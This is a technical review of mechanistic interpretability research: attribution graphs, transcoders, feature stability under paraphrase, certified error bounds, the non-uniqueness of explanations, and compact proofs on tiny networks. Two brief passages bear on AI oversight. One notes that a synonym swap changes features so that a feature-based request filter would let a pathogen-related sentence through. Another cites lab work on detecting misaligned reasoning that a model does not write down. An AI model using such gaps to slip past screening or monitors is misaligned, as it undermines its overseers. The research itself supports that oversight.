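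Predictions about interventions are more reliable across a few layers than across many. In one test, the calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. In another, the team disturbed both the original model and its corrected replacement. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

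Cross-layer features can also make a computation look shorter than it is. When each feature wrote to only one layer, a graph for a prompt about Copenhagen contained a seven-step path through "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged these steps into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may use the repeated steps, so a short path in a graph is weak evidence that the model takes few steps.

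A graph describes a single prompt, and combining graphs into rules for every prompt is harder. The direct connection between two features is the same on all inputs, so in principle researchers could read it just once. For addition, this worked quite well: features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Elsewhere, many strong connections join features that are never active together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To study them, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

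### Adding attention and automatic labels

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by pairs of query and key features and adds this information to the graphs. This helps explain why a head attends to "Sally", which the original graphs did not show.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) builds transcoders for every part of GPT-2. One type imitates the queries and keys that determine where an attention head attends, another imitates what the head copies, and a third imitates the MLP layers. About 10 to 20 query features and as many key features are active at each token, so a single pair of tokens can involve 100 to 400 feature pairs in one head, most of which have to be left out to keep a graph readable.

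Grouping and labelling features takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied only on example texts. They mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in those texts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to annotate the graphs. The model describes each feature based on five example texts and the words the feature promotes, then groups the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. On 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated, a language model could match the automatic groups to their features and texts at least as easily as the groups people had made.

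Patel and colleagues also tried 100 two-step questions about capitals. The method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97. It missed such features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none after pruning. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's likely answers, so it could produce a sensible label such as "Texas" without using the features. The steering results are better evidence that the groups are real. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, including on questions that the model had answered wrongly.

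The method works less well when the exact rule matters. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to distinguish the known steps. The method also doesn't use information about where a feature is active or which features activate it, which a person would use to tell "6 plus 9" from "ends in 5".

Labels that are easy to produce make it possible to search many graphs for something unexpected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, used another model to select ten, and found two they considered interesting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and the next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were active before the text mentioned any water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to output a river's name.

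### Features that change after a paraphrase

If a graph explains how a model understands a sentence, the explanation should stay similar after a harmless change of wording. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small open models with autoencoders and single-layer transcoders. They replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The table gives the results for the worst layer.

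| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Transcoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full paraphrase | Transcoder, full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | not tested | 0.12 | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means that only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.05 means that about 2 do. GPT-2's autoencoder is the least stable. The GPT-2 transcoder is much more stable, but in both Gemma models the transcoders are less stable than the autoencoders, so neither type is more stable in general.

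In the paper's main example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features about microbes. After a synonym swap, the most active features are about workplace culture. A filter that used these features to screen requests would block the first sentence and allow the second.

Some or all of the instability may come from the model itself rather than the replacement network, because the model may process the sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's next-word prediction changes after 21% of the one-word swaps, and in those cases a faithful account should change too. In the other 79%, the most likely next word stays the same, but the steps behind it may still change. Comparing the overlap separately for these two groups would help show how much of the instability comes from the model.

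The measure is also strict because it counts exact features, regardless of their meaning. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Different features promoted the word in different contexts, and a researcher would group them into one supernode in a graph. A paraphrase could therefore replace many features without changing a grouped graph much. Grouping wouldn't remove the difference in the pathogen example, though, because the meaning of the labels changes.

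### Certified bounds for one layer at a time

Trying out paraphrases can reveal a bad case, but it can't rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore use formal verification, which proves a limit for every point in a set of possible inputs. For an autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder (TC), they look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove that

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

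holds for every activity $h$ in the set. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any single number of the vector. The verifier gives an upper bound on the worst error, and an attack that searches for bad inputs gives a lower one, so the true value lies between them.

For GPT-2's autoencoder in layer 1, the certified bound is below 1, which isn't negligible because changing the words in a sentence can move the residual stream itself by about as much. The gap grows in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. The lower bound rises along with the upper one, so the increase doesn't come only from the verifier overestimating the gap.

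Retraining reduced the gap. The best method trains the autoencoder on whole sets of possible activity instead of single examples. In layer 6 of GPT-2, it lowered the certified bound by about 90%. It also cut the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 13.9, which should make the activity easier to read. Stability improved much less. Of the 20 most active features, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three that they remain for every input in the set. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity, since the retrained autoencoder follows the model more closely.

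These guarantees apply to each layer separately. Ideally, the verifier would follow the full set of allowed synonyms from the input through every attention and MLP layer. Current verifiers can't do this for a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new set at each layer from the activity that altered sentences produce there. An untested combination of synonyms could produce activity outside that set. The bounds also take the original model's activity as input, so they don't limit the error that builds up when several replacement layers run in a row.

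An attribution graph avoids that build-up on the prompt it was built for by adding error terms. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each input separately partly defeats the purpose of finding the model's general mechanism. Their experiments don't include cross-layer transcoders or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they don't refute the Dallas and addition results. But they are a reason to try to reproduce such results on differently worded prompts, as Patel and colleagues did for capitals with many different cities.

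### The method's place in laboratories in 2026

Other groups can now build these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions by several groups for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

Some researchers would rather trace the original neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues more broadly against training a second model to approximate the first, and considers superposition the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in one well-known image network. Both come from the company Goodfire, and their conclusions fit Arora's compact neuron circuits. Tracing neurons would remove the doubt about whether a replacement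 model is faithful, but researchers would still have to label and group the neurons and explain attention.

The larger laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly useful for safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had given priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

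For that kind of monitoring, a quick reading of intermediate steps may be more useful than a full graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens by fitting it separately to different kinds of activity and discarding the noisy ones. The new version finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably but doesn't trace how the model computed them. According to Lindsey's update, such steps are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

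## Proof and uniqueness: testing explanations on very small networks

For a network with a few dozen weights, researchers can come close to checking an explanation against every possible input and listing all the other explanations that would fit. Nobody can do either for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can therefore use small networks to find out whether an explanation is the only one that passes the usual tests, and whether anyone can prove that it holds for every input.

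### Two readings of one small network

Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so this is XOR again. One reader describes it as "OR but not AND", because $h_1$ is positive when at least one input is on and $h_2$ is positive only when both are. Another reader writes "count the ones, and subtract two if both are on". Both descriptions give the right output for all four input combinations, so running the network on them can't distinguish between the descriptions.

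Patching can, because it produces three combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that never occur in normal use.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | How it arises | Network's output | "OR but not AND" | "Count, then subtract" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No input on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | One input on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Both inputs on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Patching | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Patching | −1 | 0 | −1 |
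| 0 | 1 | Patching | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The counting rule gives the exact output in every row, and "OR but not AND" fails in the last three. But if we only checked whether the output was above 0.5, as we might for a yes-or-no answer, both rules would be right in all six rows, and we could no longer use the experiment to choose between them.

For a new input, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the network outputs $1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which neither reader's rule predicts. The second reader could change the rule to "add the inputs, then subtract twice any excess over one", but that only restates the network's formula in words.

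### Counting explanations in tiny logic networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that a computer could search through the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They used it to try the two usual ways of explaining a network.

In the first, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. The team ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed, layer by layer, the logic gates each unit could represent. In the network above, for example, $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A dividing line between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. An interpretation is valid only if all its gates fit together up to the output. Interpreting $h_1$ as AND fails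 because neither unit would then distinguish one active input from none. The trained network had far more valid interpretations, about 536 per circuit and 45,543 in total.

In the second approach, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher patches the activity that supposedly represents one step of the algorithm and records how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR. Both scored 100%, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

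As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in different units counts as a different explanation. If two units do the same job, there is a separate entry for each, although one sentence could cover both. The circuit test also shows only that a circuit works alone, not that the full network relies on it. The two algorithms that both scored 100% are harder to dismiss.

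Training a network on more tasks may reduce the number of valid explanations, but a larger network can still have thousands. When Méloux's team trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then stopped changing significantly. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of the neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

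### Translations that fit any algorithm

The second approach comes from a theory called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. One needs a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a matching translation $\omega$ for interventions, such that

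$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } i) = \text{algorithm after intervention } \omega(i).$$

In their example, a ReLU network compares two pairs of inputs. Two of its units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero when $x_1 = x_2$, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The translation treats the two units as one yes-or-no variable, "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same", and ignores their exact values.

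The definition doesn't limit how complicated a translation can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some possible activity leading to each output. The first condition means that a layer's activity always identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore work out what the algorithm would do with that input, and pick activity that makes the remaining layers give the corresponding answer. The translation then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to carry the input along.

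Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations on real models. One task was to continue sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm they tested first determines the order of the names, then chooses between them. With a flexible translation, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task with two possible answers, accuracy on random networks was above 80%.

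One of the algorithms for the simpler task stayed near 50% with every translation. The team thinks the translations were too small for that algorithm, so the theorem's perfect fit can be hard to find in practice.

Most researchers allow only linear translations, which use weighted sums of a layer's activity. These gave more sensible results. During the training of a model with 410 million weights, the fit of the linear translation roughly tracked how well the model did the names task. But linear translations can miss information that a network stores in other forms, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

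### Narrowing the field with new inputs and interventions

A translation that only fits the examples used to build it should fail on others. Sutter's team trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, where its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to judge a computational explanation is by how well it generalises and predicts. Gao's account of the bracket circuit met this standard when it predicted the mistakes on long lists.

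A researcher should also compare a method's score on a trained network with its score on a randomised one, not just with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. Even when BERT's weights were random, a simple probe could partly predict whether a film review was positive.

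The paper also recommends more targeted interventions for networks with redundant pathways. Suppose two paths each compute the right answer, and the output is 1 if either path gives 1. A circuit with only the first path always gives the right answer, and so does one with only the second. Both are equally simple, so we can't choose between them on simplicity. But if we take an input whose answer is 0 and force the second path to 1, the full network's output changes to 1. If the explanation with only the first path were correct, the output would stay at 0. Forcing the first path to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way, which leaves the correct explanation, the one that includes both paths.

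Some ambiguity may be harmless. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues point out that a person who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. That works as long as the explanations agree, but two that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one.

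### When two interpretations are equivalent

If several descriptions pass, some may be the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. By this definition, the two readings of the XOR network are not equivalent. If the first unit gave 1 whether one input or both were on, the network would still fit "OR but not AND", but that unit would not count how many inputs were on.

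Nobody can list every network that fits an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation. Then they check whether a model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. The score is 1 if each is closer about half the time, and 0 if the model is always closer to its own variant. The method doesn't require a description of either algorithm.

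Sun and Toneva first tested the method on programs whose workings they already knew. They wrote six transformer programs that check whether ten numbers are exactly the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Four sort the numbers first, and the other two count to find duplicates. With 100 variants of each program, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting program scored 0.01. Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the names task. Pairs from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. This matches earlier work that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

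A high score indicates that two models work in similar ways, but it does not show how either one works. The language-model test also requires knowing which parts of the model lie outside the circuit. Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so choosing a different one could change the variants and perhaps the score.

### Proving a model's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a model's accuracy they could prove by using an explanation of how it works. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

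The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller. If the input contains 40, 41 and two much smaller numbers, 41 gets about 77% of the attention. If it contains one 41 and three 40s, 41 still gets about 53%. If the head copies 40 and 41 equally strongly, the model outputs 41 in both cases. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

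The simplest proof uses none of this and consists of running a model on all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but inputs of ten numbers would require about $10^{18}$ runs.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Take the input 10, 25, 40, 30. Simpler inputs keep the largest number, 40, and the last, 30, but use only one of the other two, as in 40, 10, 10, 30. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all of these simpler inputs, it is also right on the original, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The proof also assumes the least favourable order and counts any input it doesn't cover as a mistake, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the model's real accuracy.

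Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by treating all numbers well below the largest as a group and assuming that the head copies the most harmful of them. This assumption is tolerable because the head gives these numbers little attention.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
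| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the smaller numbers, without tracking shared causes | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they divide effects between parts of the model before finding each part's worst case. Suppose two parts both depend on the last number. When it is odd, the first part subtracts 10 from the right answer's score and the second adds between 9 and 11. When it is even, the first adds nothing and the second adds between −1 and 1. Together they never lower the score by more than 1. But adding the worst case of each part gives $-10 - 1 = -11$, which would require the last number to be both odd and even. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this error by moving the second part's average for each last number, here 10 or 0, into the first part before looking for the worst cases.

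The results suggest that explanations can be graded by their proofs: a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both. Among proofs of similar length that used the simplest description of attention, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the description more closely, although closeness of fit explained only about 40% of the variation. The work also exposed some gaps in understanding. The team couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, because they didn't know how the weights produce copying.

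### How small errors build up

The worst-case approach can give very weak guarantees when a proof combines several approximations. In the transformers above, the product of four matrices determines where the head attends. One simple pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", describes this product very well. Its strength is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guaranteed accuracy useless.

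A rough calculation shows how this gets worse with depth. If each of 20 steps can be off by 10% and all the errors go in the same direction, the result can be $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times the correct value. If the errors are independent and as likely to go up as down, the result is typically off by about 45%. A proof can use the smaller figure only if someone shows why the errors don't all go in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason. Ladner and Althoff's certified bounds for replacement networks avoid this problem only because they cover one layer at a time.

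Later work has extended such proofs to more small models without removing the obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns rival explanations of the same networks into proofs. The authors' own explanation gives stronger guarantees with shorter proofs, and they argue that earlier ones were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the MLP layer computes its output in the networks that add by rotation. Earlier researchers had described only what the layer contributes. The paper explains the computation as numerical integration, in which a sum over many units approximates the area under a curve, and supports this with a formal proof.

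*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves the narrower claim that a circuit stays faithful throughout a continuous range of inputs, whereas an ordinary faithfulness score covers only the sampled inputs. The proof doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since several circuits could have the same guarantee.

### Transformers compiled from known programs

When an interpretability method gives an odd explanation of an ordinary trained network, researchers can't tell whether the method or the network is responsible. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a program in RASP, the language that describes transformers, into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what the resulting network computes. They can run an interpretability method on that network and compare its explanation with the program. They could test methods for extracting programs from trained transformers this way.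 The paper also suggests replacing part of a trained model with a compiled part to check whether researchers have understood what the original part does.

Compiled models are a fairly easy test. The paper lists limits in what programs the compiler can express, how efficient the resulting models are and how closely they resemble real ones, and says nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. The weights of compiled models come from a tidy program, so they needn't contain anything like Othello-GPT's sometimes incorrect rules or GPT-2's features spread over several heads. A method that fails on compiled models is unreliable, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on trained models. The variants of Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting programs are somewhat closer to real models because they keep a known interpretation while the architecture and weights vary.

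### Trained networks with 10 to 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has instead collected tiny trained networks that have no known program inside them. Its collection, *AlgZoo*, was released in 2026 and contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update their hidden units by the same rule at each step.

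ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the model on sample inputs. One way to judge the estimate is to check that it is at least as close to the real accuracy as an estimate made by running the model on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights, reads two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After reading $x_0$, its two units hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After reading $x_1$, they hold

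$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

The score for position 0 is the first unit minus the second, which is $x_1 - x_0$, and the score for position 1 is the negative of that. The network therefore always picks the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two.

The trained version does almost the same. It has six activation regions and is always right in four of them. In the other two, the weights it gives to $x_0$ and $x_1$ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the line where its answer changes is slightly tilted. ARC used the tilt to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get that close.

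ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that could easily have gone the other way counts as one bit, and a match to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11. The whole explanation totals about 40 bits. ARC considers the network fully understood because training plausibly had to select its weights to about the same precision.

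Checking regions one by one works only for very small networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, as it does in the exact decision trees. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC says it "more-or-less" understands the network.

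The next one that ARC has studied closely has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can explain some of its units quite precisely. At each step, units 2 and 4 change approximately as follows:

$$h_2 \leftarrow h_2 + h_4, \qquad h_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4),$$

where the right-hand sides use the old values. If the inputs are 3, 1 and 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none was positive, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Unit 7 holds the largest number so far, again with zero as the minimum, minus the latest number. Units 6 and 1 hold the same difference but leave one earlier number out of the comparison: unit 6 ignores the number just before the latest, and unit 1 ignores the one before that. By extending this idea,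 ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it uses 22 hidden units.

That still doesn't explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have many connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to those in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and ARC hasn't dealt with the resulting errors. It therefore has no estimate of the accuracy that can compete with sampling, and has published the problem as a challenge to other researchers. In an August 31 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

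The challenge doesn't require a worst-case proof, so unexplained errors matter less than they did for Gross and colleagues. An estimate can treat them as typical noise, as long as it is close on average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a network can make estimation easier. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each about once in a million inputs. Sampling would need around $10^{18}$ inputs to estimate how often that happens. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results.

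ARC wants an algorithm that can find and use such structure in any trained network, even if no person could read the result. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the networks. ARC compares this to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder.
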